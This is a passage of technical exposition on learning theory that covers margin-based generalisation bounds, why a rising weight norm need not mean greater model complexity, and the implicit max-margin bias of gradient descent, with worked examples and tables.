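Other reference levels give the same limit, because they cancel when one adds the inequalities for a set of signs and for its opposite. A set of k = (R/γ)² points attains the limit if each point lies on its own axis at distance R from the origin. For any labelling, the vector whose weight on each point's axis is that point's label divided by √k has length 1 and gives every point a margin of R/√k, which is exactly γ. This construction needs at least (R/γ)² features. With fewer, the VC dimension gives a smaller upper limit, because if the class γ-shatters a set with levels at zero, it can also label that set in every way.

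The quantity (R/γ)² therefore replaces the number of features. With R = 1, it is 100 for γ = 0.1 and 10,000 for γ = 0.01. The second value equals the number of training examples in the calculation above. Linear classifiers can fit any labels on 10,000 suitably placed points with a margin of 0.01, so fitting 10,000 examples with that margin is not necessarily evidence that a classifier has learned anything.

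Generalisation bounds derived directly from this dimension tend to have large constants. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) gives a bound that uses the dimension at scale γ/16, where the dimension can be as high as 256·(R/γ)² for linear functions. For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, all with at least that margin, the resulting limit on the error rate is about 300, compared with 0.21 from the Rademacher bound.

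### Successive improvements

Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the first margin bounds for linear classifiers in 1999. When every training example has a margin of at least γ, their bound on the test error shrinks as 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the Rademacher bound shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. When some margins are smaller, their bound also shrinks as 1/√n but has an extra factor of ln n, which Bartlett and Mendelson removed in 2002 with the Rademacher argument.

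McAllester (2003), in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, was the first to cover both cases with one formula. A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a classifier whose weights are drawn at random for each prediction. The penalty depends on how far the distribution of these weights is from one chosen before seeing the data. If a linear classifier has large margins, small random changes to w rarely change its predictions, so a fairly broad distribution around w performs almost as well as w. McAllester's bound still contained a term of about √(ln n/n), which remains even when all the margins are large. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) removed it in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*.

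The table shows how the penalty depends on n and γ when R = 1 and every training example has a margin of at least γ. It omits the confidence terms and sets all constant factors to 1, so the numbers are useful only for comparing rates. The last two columns are for γ = 0.1.

| Year | Penalty | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | (ln n)²/(γ²n) | 0.85 | 0.019 |
| 2002 | 1/(γ√n) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
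| 2003 | ln n/(γ²n) + √(ln n/n) | 0.12 | 0.0051 |
| 2020 | ln n/(γ²n) | 0.092 | 0.0014 |
| 2025 | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.056 | 0.0010 |

The last row comes from the theorem of Larsen and Schalburg. Let L be the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, and let R = 1. There is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector of length 1 and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

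test error ≤ L + c·[ √( L·( ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

For other values of R, γ/R replaces γ. When L = 0, the square root is zero and the fast rate remains. When L is a fixed positive share, the square root dominates for large n and shrinks like 1/(γ√n), as in the Rademacher bound. With L = 5%, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the margin part of the square root is 0.0045, compared with 0.0083 under the 2020 bound. Larsen and Schalburg accept that one might call the improvement small. It matters because no bound that uses only these quantities can have a better rate.

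### The random-projection argument

The proofs of the last two bounds replace the infinitely many weight vectors with finitely many and add up their chances of failure, as for a finite class. Rounding every weight to a grid would also leave finitely many vectors, but their number would grow exponentially with the number of features. Grønlund and colleagues therefore reduce the number of dimensions first. They multiply the weight vector and all the inputs by the same random matrix, which maps them into k dimensions. By a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this approximately preserves dot products, and the chance that a given one changes by more than ε is at most exp(−ε²k), up to constants.

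An example with margin γ stays on the correct side if the projection changes its dot product with w by less than γ/2. For most examples to stay there, the dimension k needs to be only about 1/γ², times a logarithm. The next step rounds the projected weight vector to a grid with spacing 1/√k. The number of grid points of moderate length is exponential in k, so its logarithm is proportional to k, and the penalty for choosing among them is about k/n. Setting k to about (ln n)/γ² gives the bound in the 2020 row of the table.

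The constants in this proof are large. Grønlund and colleagues set the number of dimensions, k, to 240·(R/γ)²·ln n, which is about 221,000 when R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. This is far more than the number of examples, so the proof gives no guarantee at this sample size, while the simpler Rademacher bound gives 0.21.

The factor ln n arises because the projection moves a few examples too far, and the 2020 proof counts all of these as additional errors. Making these errors negligible requires a larger k. Larsen and Schalburg noticed that the projection distorts training examples and new examples in much the same way, so most of the effect cancels in the difference between test and training error. They show that the chance of a harmful distortion depends only on an example's original margin, and use Rademacher complexity to bound the difference that remains. They can therefore use a smaller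 k, of about ln(e/L)/γ².

*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) extends the technique to classifiers that take a weighted vote among a finite set of simple rules. It proves an upper bound that matches the known lower bound almost everywhere.

### What "tight" means

Larsen and Schalburg call their bound tight because it matches, up to a constant factor, a lower bound from Grønlund and colleagues. Under that lower bound, for given values of n, γ and L, there is some data distribution for which, with constant probability, some weight vector has a gap of about this size. The gap may be smaller for the data someone actually has, or for the classifier a sensible training method would choose.

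The lower bound for L = 0 uses a distribution in which the number of possible inputs is roughly proportional to n/ln n, and all of them are equally likely and have positive labels. Each input has the value R/√2 in a coordinate of its own and in one coordinate that all the inputs share. There are enough inputs that, with constant probability, at least (R/γ)² of them never occur in the training set. A small positive weight on the shared coordinate is enough to give every training example a margin of γ. The weight vector can also have negative weights on the individual coordinates of (R/γ)²/16 of the missing inputs, which makes their margins −γ, and still have length below 1. This classifier has margin γ on all of the training data but misclassifies those missing inputs, which make up a share of the distribution proportional to (R/γ)²·ln n/n.

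A support vector machine trained on the same data would make no mistakes. Its weight vector is a sum of training examples with positive coefficients, so it has a positive weight on the shared coordinate and zero weight for every input that did not occur. It therefore classifies everything as positive. Grønlund and colleagues describe the lower bound as "purely existential" and note that an algorithm could do better.

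They also prove a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm. For each algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/100, its error is at least of order (R/γ)²/n, even though some weight vector of length 1 has margin γ on all of the training examples. The inputs in this construction lie on (R/γ)² separate axes, and their labels are fixed in advance by coin tosses. A single input has nearly all of the probability, so most of the others never appear in training. An algorithm can only guess their labels, because the training examples give no information about them. Adding a second group of inputs with noisy labels gives a similar result for L above zero. Memorisation is the only way to learn such data, which is usually not the case in real problems.

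Koltchinskii and Panchenko had already shown that the factor 1/γ in the slower kind of bound cannot be improved for general classes. In their example, each input is an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses, with the k-th toss recorded as ±1/√(2·ln(k + 1)), and predictor k outputs the k-th entry. The correct label is always positive, so every predictor has a test error of one half. Among the first 2ⁿ predictors, on average about one is right on all n training examples, and its margin is at least about 0.85/√n. At that margin, 1/(γ√n) is about 1.2 for every n, which is compatible with a test error of one half. If the penalty contained 1/√γ instead of 1/γ, it would shrink to zero as n grew, and the bound would be false.

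The standard VC bound is tight for some classes with a given VC dimension. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) points out that this does not show the bound is tight for linear classifiers, even without a margin, because the class used to prove tightness can produce labellings that linear classifiers apparently cannot.

More information about the distribution can improve the margin bound. *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (2010) considers inputs that may be very long in a few directions but are short in all the others. If there are k long directions and the rest of each input has length at most b, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most 1.5·(b²/γ² + k + 1). Suppose that one feature takes values up to 100, the rest of each input has length at most 1, and γ is 0.1. The largest input length R is then about 100, so (R/γ)² is about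 a million, while the more detailed formula gives 153.

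## Why a small norm implies simplicity but a large norm does not imply complexity

People who infer complexity from a rising norm usually reason that, because a small weight norm limits capacity at a given functional margin, a model whose norm rose during training has become more complex.

A small norm provably limits capacity. If every functional margin is at least 1 and the norm is at most B, the geometric margin is at least 1/B, and the fat-shattering dimension at that scale is at most (RB)². A measured rise in the norm does not show that complexity has risen, because (RB)² is only an upper bound. When B goes from 1 to 100, the bound grows by a factor of 10,000, but the quantity it bounds may rise, stay the same or fall.

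Nor does it help that the best margin bounds are tight, because a training method may never choose the weight vectors that attain them.

Because a small norm implies simplicity, some kinds of complexity require a large norm. If no small-norm model can implement the rule a task needs at a given margin, any model that solves the task with that margin must have a large norm. But a large norm alone does not imply that a model is complex.

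### A simple rule with a large norm

Suppose a factory sorts metal rods that are either 1 cm too long (label +1) or 1 cm too short (label −1). The first feature is the error in length, measured in metres, so it is 0.01 or −0.01. The second is the workshop temperature relative to its average, which is +1 or −1 equally often for long and short rods. To give all four possible inputs a functional margin of at least 1, a linear rule must satisfy

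0.01w₁ − |w₂| ≥ 1.

The solution with the smallest norm is w = (100, 0), which has norm 100 and geometric margin γ = 0.01. The input length R is just over 1, so (R/γ)² is about 10,000. With 10,000 training examples, the middle term of the Rademacher bound is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Yet the rule only checks whether the first feature is positive. Someone who decided in advance to consider only rules that check the sign of one feature, or the reverse of such rules, would have four to choose from. With 1,000 rods, Hoeffding's inequality would then limit the chance of a gap above five percentage points to about 5%.

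Measuring the error in centimetres instead multiplies the first feature by 100. The solution becomes w = (1, 0), with norm 1 and margin 1, and every prediction stays the same. R is now √2, so (R/γ)² falls to 2, and the middle term for 10,000 examples falls to about 0.03.

With only two features, the VC dimension limits capacity to 2, so 10,000 overstates even the capacity of the class. Adding 10,000 more features would make that figure realistic, but the rule that depends only on length would still be the same threshold.

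Standardising the features, so that each has a size of about 1, fixes the problem with the rods but not every such case. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side, and the label depends on which one shows the higher temperature. The standardised readings are either both close to +1 or both close to −1, and they always differ by 0.01. The separator with the smallest norm is (100, −100), which has a norm of 141, even though the rule only compares two numbers.

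The norm can also be smaller for the more complex of two rules. Suppose each of 100 training rods has its own serial-number feature, equal to 1 for that rod and 0 for all others. A rule that sets each feature's weight to its rod's label gets every training label right with a functional margin of 1. Its norm is √100 = 10, a tenth of the norm of the length rule in metres, but it is a lookup table that outputs zero for any new rod. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee for a norm of 10 with only 100 examples.

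### Effective degrees of freedom

Comparing such rules properly requires a measure of effective complexity. Statisticians often use effective degrees of freedom, which Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, define as

df = (1/σ²)·Σ cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is a training label, ŷᵢ is the fitted value for the same example and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The covariance is large if the fitted value moves with the noise in its own label. On average, the total squared error on the training labels is 2σ²·df lower than on fresh labels for the same inputs, so df also measures how far the training error flatters the model.

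In a linear smoother, the fitted values are ŷ = Hy for some fixed matrix H, and df is the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the weight of a label in its own fitted value. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) works out some standard cases. Least squares on p independent features has p degrees of freedom. Averaging the labels of the k nearest neighbours, with each point counted as its own neighbour, has n/k. Ridge regression, which is least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖², has

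df = Σⱼ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ),

where the dⱼ are the singular values of the data matrix and indicate how much the inputs vary in each direction. A direction counts almost fully if dⱼ² is much larger than λ, and hardly at all if it is much smaller.

For 100 rods spread evenly over the four types of input, the squared singular values are 0.01 and 100 when the length is in metres. Without a penalty, df is 2 in either unit, while the norm is 100 in metres and 1 in centimetres. With λ = 1, the norm is 0.99 in both units, but df is 1.00 in metres and 1.98 in centimetres. In metres, the penalty shrinks the length's contribution almost to zero.

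In ridge regression, too, a rising norm can be good evidence of greater complexity. Kaufman and Rosset (2013) point out in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* that, on fixed data, weakening the penalty raises the degrees of freedom and never lowers the norm. If the norm has risen because someone reduced the penalty λ, the fit has become more flexible.

This depends on how one controls the norm. If a cap on the norm replaces the penalty, Kaufman and Rosset show that raising the cap can lower df. In their example with two observations, df rises until the cap is about 2.4 times its starting value, then falls steadily as the cap rises to 10 times that value. The noise in the example is mostly in one direction, and once the cap is high, the fitted values barely move in that direction. Kaufman and Rosset call the example contrived because it needs noise of unequal size.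 If the noise is normal with equal variance, removing the cap altogether can never lower df.

The link also weakens when models differ in size. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied linear regression and random-feature models, networks that train only their output weights. Of two models with the same norm, the one with more parameters than training examples had lower test error than the one with fewer. The norm alone therefore does not determine test error, even in these simple models.

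Degrees of freedom (df) can also misrepresent complexity. Janson and colleagues consider two measurements, each with a true value of 10,000 and noise of variance 1. Their procedure may fit only one of them and must predict zero for the other, so it fits the larger. A tiny change in the noise can alter which one is larger and move a fitted value from 0 to about 10,000. In their simulation, df was about 5,630, whereas fitting both measurements freely has a df of 2. Df measures how a fitting procedure responds to noise, and a procedure can be very unstable even if every predictor it returns is simple. One also cannot compute df from a single set of trained weights. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) notes that df equals n, the number of training labels, for any smoother that fits those labels exactly.

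### Rank, sparsity and description length

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Doubling a matrix doubles its norm but does not change its rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a case in which training raises the norm while the solution becomes closer to rank one. The task is to fill in the missing entry x of a 2×2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The norm of this matrix is √(x² + 2), which is smallest at x = 0.

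The rank is 2 for every x, so it does not change as the norm grows. Razin and Cohen therefore use effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the singular values, after dividing them by their sum so that they can be treated as probabilities. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, so the norm is 1.4 and the effective rank is 2. At x = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the norm has risen to 10.1 and the effective rank has fallen to 1.06.

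Razin and Cohen train a product of two or more matrices to match the three known entries. They prove that, for common random starting weights, there is a probability of one half that x grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero. The product's norm then tends to infinity and its effective rank to 1. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, but x also grew as the loss fell in experiments with ordinary gradient descent. The norm of a product is at most the product of its factors' norms, so the trained weights must grow too.

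Rank doesn't help in the rod example, because any linear rule with a single output has rank 1. Sparsity, the number of nonzero weights, works better, since the length rule uses one weight in either unit and the lookup table uses 100. But sparsity depends on the choice of features. Rotating the two rod features by 45 degrees turns (100, 0) into about (70.7, 70.7), which has the same norm but two nonzero weights. Trained networks also rarely have weights of exactly zero, so someone has to decide which weights are small enough to ignore, and that cutoff depends on the scale of the weights. A rule with a single weight can also be very intricate, such as the sign of sin(wx).

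Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a predictor in some agreed code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-part code, which gives the parameters first and then the training labels, using the model's predictions to shorten the second part. A more complicated model shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds. Large weights add little to the description length, because multiplying a weight by 100 at a fixed precision adds fewer than seven bits.

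The table compares the three rules for sorting rods. There are 102 features in all, so its code uses seven bits to name a feature. It uses one bit for the direction of a threshold and one bit for each label in the lookup table.

| Measure | Length in metres | Length in centimetres | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| df of least squares on the features used | 1 | 1 | 100 |
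| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonzero weights | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Description length in bits | about 8 | about 8 | about 100 |

A different code would give different lengths. A good code for neural networks is hard to find, and Yang and colleagues note that the precision of the weights affects the result. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a program's length is easy to compute, but that it is less clear how to measure the length of the function a network computes.

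As a practical substitute, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measure how far a trained network can be compressed, for example by rounding its weights, before its loss rises by a set amount. A network that memorises its data should tolerate less compression than one with a general solution, even if both have the same loss. They compared compressibility with the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. In the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a higher coefficient tended to go with lower compressibility, and for rounding the relation was linear over much of training. The result still depends on the compression method and the permitted rise in loss.

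Yang and colleagues measure complexity without encoding the weights. They train on a growing part of the data, add up the bits needed to encode each next block of labels, and subtract the bits that the final model needs for the same labels. On two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference correlated with the generalisation error at above 0.9. Like degrees of freedom, this measure describes a whole training procedure, and computing it requires many training runs.

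### Musat's theorem on norm and program length

One recent theorem ties the norm to simplicity far more closely than the margin bounds do. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and gain a unit of memory at every step. With enough steps they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and has a limited size. Musat proves that

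minimum of ‖θ‖²/δ² over all networks that compute f ~ K(f)/log₂K(f),

where θ contains all the weights and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The left side contains the squared norm. The same result holds for the sum of the absolute weights divided by δ, and for higher powers.

Every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so it adds at least 1 to N = ‖θ‖²/δ². A network therefore has at most N nonzero weights, and both halves of the proof rely on counting them.

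One half turns a network into a program. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, so one can remove them, and at most about N remain. To describe the network, it is enough to list the nonzero weights. Locating each one takes about log₂N bits, and the values and all other details take a number of bits proportional to N. Adding a fixed program that simulates any such network gives

K(f) ≤ N·log₂N + O(N),

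where O(N) stands for a term at most proportional to N. It follows that N cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network. Musat takes a large square matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ and stores the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero entries. If the matrix has b rows and k nonzero entries, there are at least (b²/k)ᵏ ways to place them, so their positions can encode k·log₂(b²/k) bits. For a suitable b, each nonzero weight stores close to log₂K(f) bits, so about K(f)/log₂K(f) weights are enough for the shortest program. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads the matrix one entry at a time, and a fixed set of other weights runs the program. These additions become negligible as the program gets longer.

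The convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but with Musat's choice of b the matrix needs about 375,000 nonzero weights. For a trillion bits, the construction still uses about twice as many as the limiting formula gives.

A small norm implies simplicity only if weights have fixed precision. If weights could be any real numbers, a single weight could store an entire program in its digits. The rule for sorting rods makes the same predictions with any positive weight on the length, so without a smallest permitted positive weight, its norm could be arbitrarily close to zero. If that smallest weight is δ, the rule's smallest possible norm is δ, even if training produced a weight of 100.

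Musat also derives a guarantee for individual networks. If a network fits all n training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new data is at most about (N·log₂N)/n, plus terms that include an unspecified constant times ‖θ‖²/n. For N = 50,000, it takes about 8 million examples to bring the leading term below 10%. As with the margin bounds, only a small norm gives a guarantee.

### Jacot's theorem on circuit size

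*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its result to its input, to circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It defines a function's complexity as the number of gates needed to approximate it to within an error ε, and studies how fast this number grows as ε shrinks.

Jacot does not use the ordinary weight norm. In a simplified form, the measure is

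Σ |θᵢ|·(typical size of ∂f/∂θᵢ),

so each weight counts in proportion to its effect on the output. For the rule in metres this is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and in centimetres it is 1 × 1 = 1. For the lookup table it is 10, if one takes the root mean square over the 100 rods as the typical size. Unlike the weight norm, this measure does not change with the units, and it ranks the lookup table as the more complex rule. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated weighting, which Jacot calls R(θ).

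The proof again has two halves. If R(θ) is small, one can delete all but about (R(θ)/ε)² connections without changing the output by more than ε, and then convert the remaining network into a circuit. In the other direction, Jacot combines a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one ResNet with a small R(θ). But converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R(θ) guarantees only a circuit of at most the square of the optimal size, up to constants.

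R(θ) also depends on how smooth the function is. Jacot's example is a step function, which takes very few gates to compute at any accuracy but has a jump that the smoothness condition does not allow. The classifier for the rods computes such a step if it outputs a label instead of a number.

### Why the minimum matters

Both theorems concern the smallest norm among all networks that compute or approximate a given function. A trained network is only one of these networks, so its norm cannot be below that minimum but can be far above it. In many architectures, one can increase the norm without changing the function.

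So only the half of Musat's proof that turns a network into a program applies to a trained network. If N rises from 1,000 to 100,000 during training, the leading term of the upper limit on K(f) rises from about 10,000 bits to about 1.7 million, but the function may have become either more complex or simpler. A network with N = 100,000 can compute a function that always gives the same answer.

Inferring greater complexity from a rising norm would be sound if the network had close to the smallest possible norm for its function both before and after the rise. Weight decay pushes the network toward that minimum, and Musat proves that with a suitably chosen penalty, the best possible solution compresses the data almost as well as any program could. The proof covers only global optima of the training objective, and Musat does not analyse whether training reaches them.

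## Norm growth that changes only the scale of the output

If a linear rule can separate the training data, gradient descent on logistic regression without weight decay raises the weight norm without limit, beyond what the decision boundary needs. Late in training, most of the rise changes only the scale of the output.

Logistic regression trains a linear classifier to predict probabilities. For an input x, the predicted probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). An example with functional margin m has a logistic loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss falls from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.0067 at m = 5 but never reaches zero.

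### Why no finite weights minimise the loss

If w separates the training data, all the functional margins are positive. Doubling w doubles the margins and lowers the loss on every example. Doubling it again lowers the loss further, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step along the negative gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here the negative gradient is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a positive coefficient. Its dot product with any separating vector is a sum of positive numbers, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But with small enough steps, gradient descent on a smooth loss always drives the gradient towards zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that every functional margin, and therefore the norm, must tend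 to infinity.

They also found the direction in which the weights grow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the weight vector of the hard-margin SVM. For almost every data set the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The direction w/‖w‖ therefore converges to the one with the largest geometric margin γ, whatever the starting point and the (small enough) step size. Since ‖ŵ‖ = 1/γ, the norm grows roughly as (log t)/γ.

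The proof depends on how quickly the loss flattens. When an example's functional margin m is large, its coefficient in the negative gradient is about e^(−m). Suppose w has norm 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their functional margins are 10 and 20, so the closer example's coefficient is about 22,000 times the other's. As the norm grows, the closest examples provide almost all of each step, and the starting point and early steps contribute a negligible share of w. In the limit, w is a sum of the closest examples with nonnegative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the SVM solution.

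The logarithm has the same cause. Each step increases the smallest functional margin, m, by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−m), so growth slows exponentially as m rises. Late in training, increasing m by another 0.69 takes about as many steps as all the training so far. Soudry and colleagues' result depends on the loss having this exponential tail, and they note that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

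### Two examples and a boundary that never moves

Suppose a positive example is at (1, 0) and a negative one is at (−1, 0). Training starts from zero with a step size of 1, and the loss is averaged over the two examples. After one step, w is (0.5, 0), which classifies both correctly. The boundary is x₁ = 0, 1 unit from each example, and later steps do not move it.

The norm is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. Between those points, the predicted probability of the correct label rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%, but the classifier still assigns every input the same label as it did after the first step. With R = 1, the capacity limit computed from the norm at a functional margin of 1, (RB)², rises from about 48 to 190. The limit computed from the actual geometric margin, (R/γ)², is 1 throughout.

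The speed of the norm's growth is more informative than its size. If the examples are at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) instead, the norm grows from about 22 after 1,000 steps to 92 after a million. This increase is about ten times that for the first pair, because the margin γ is a tenth as large. In general, each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adds about 2.3/γ to the norm.

### Loss falls quickly, margin improves slowly

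In those examples the weights had the right direction from the first step, but usually the direction has to change during training, which takes far longer than reducing the loss. The table shows training on a data set with a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −3). The values are calculated for infinitely small steps, and training time is the step size times the number of steps.

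| Training time | Training loss | Norm | Smallest functional margin | Geometric margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.95 | 1.50 | 0.769 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 6.81 | 6.20 | 0.911 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000011 | 14.08 | 13.12 | 0.932 |
| Limit | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.949 |

Between the second row and the third, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, while the gap between the geometric margin and its limit falls only from 0.037 to 0.017. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss typically falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the gap shrinks as 1/log t. Halving the remaining gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

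Over the same period the norm more than doubles, but the middle term of the margin bound, 2R/(γ√n), falls by about 2% because the geometric margin has improved. So the norm can rise while the guarantee improves. A guarantee based on the norm and a fixed functional margin of 1 would get worse, even though every functional margin is now far above 1.

Despite the slow rate, a classifier can generalise without an enormous number of steps. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, cites a proof by Shamir that the weights have a large margin on most of the training data after far fewer steps. That is enough for a good generalisation bound, which can allow for a few examples near the decision boundary.

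### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy improves

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes, and measured loss and error on validation images kept out of training. The table gives the norm of the last layer's weights.

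| Epoch (pass through the data) | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

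The norm rises by about 7 for each tenfold increase in epochs, close to the logarithmic growth that the linear theory predicts. Meanwhile, the validation error falls from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though the validation loss more than doubles, which many people would take as a sign of overfitting.

The loss on a misclassified example grows with the scale of the output. With the examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), suppose a new positive example appears at (−0.5, 0), on the wrong side of the boundary. After 1,000 steps the classifier gives its true label a probability of 3%, for a loss of 3.5. After a million steps the probability is 0.1% and the loss is 6.9. For a new positive example at (0.5, 0), on the correct side, the loss only falls from 0.031 to 0.001 over the same steps. More than a hundred such correct examples would be needed to offset the increase on the misclassified one.

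Soudry and colleagues prove that even one validation example on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary makes the validation loss grow at least as fast as log t. In the network, the validation error hardly changed between epochs 400 and 4,000. If the misclassified images accounted for all the validation loss, the average loss per mistake would have risen from about 8.5 to 13.3.

The theorem covers only part of this experiment. It applies to the last layer if the layers below stop changing and their outputs are linearly separable, which may be roughly true late in training. The training error was still 1.2% at epoch 100, so the early growth in the norm must have another explanation. Some of that growth probably came with real learning.

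Soudry and colleagues recommend using the validation error instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop training. That is sensible if only the predicted labels matter. If someone will use the predicted probabilities, the rising validation loss is a warning that the model has become overconfident about its mistakes.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 90% of inputs at (1, 0) are positive and 90% of inputs at (−1, 0) are negative, but the two training examples happen to have the usual labels. The correct weight is then log 9, or about 2.2. Gradient descent passes that value after about ten steps, and after 1,000 steps the model gives the usual labels a probability of 99.9%. The growth beyond log 9 doesn't change any predicted label, but it makes the probabilities wrong.

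Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the labels follow a logistic model with a constant amount of noise, and that there are at least as many features as examples, so the training data are separable even though the classes overlap. If training continues to convergence, the loss on new data becomes infinite, and the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities does not shrink to zero. With the right stopping time, both the loss and the probabilities approach the best possible values as the number of examples grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so one would have to choose it with validation data.

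Early stopping works here because it resembles weight decay. For any smooth convex loss and any stopping time, Wu and colleagues find a penalty on the squared norm whose solution is close to the early-stopped one. The ratio of the two norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Training for longer is therefore a little like weakening the penalty.

They also show that the late growth can do more than change the scale. For a broad class of these problems, a classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, whereas gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many. In their simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the error on new data was small at a suitable stopping time and rose as the model began to fit all the labels. The maximum-margin direction best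 separates the training set, including its noise, so it can be a poor direction for new data.

### Other optimisers maximise other margins

Gradient descent leads to the largest margin in the ℓ2 norm because it uses that norm to measure the length of its steps. It is a case of steepest descent, which takes the step that reduces the loss most for its length, measured in a norm the user chooses. With the ℓ1 norm, steepest descent becomes coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value, it becomes sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

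In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that, for the exponential loss e^(−m) and separable data, steepest descent in any norm maximises the smallest functional margin divided by that norm of w. The "ℓ1 margin" below, for example, is the functional margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights. As with gradient descent, the limit does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough.

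A single positive example at (2, 1) is enough to distinguish the methods. Starting from zero, each method moves the weights in one fixed direction and increases their norm without limit.

| Method | Direction of w | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

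Each method has the largest value in the column for its own norm. Three classifiers can therefore have the same ℓ2 norm but different margins, which tracking that norm alone would not reveal.

The design of the model also affects which margin gradient descent favours. Vardi's survey describes networks that compute a linear rule in which each feature's weight is the product of k trained numbers. For k = 2, gradient descent on those numbers favours a large ℓ1 margin, and therefore rules with few nonzero weights. If the weights were trained directly, it would favour a large ℓ2 margin instead.

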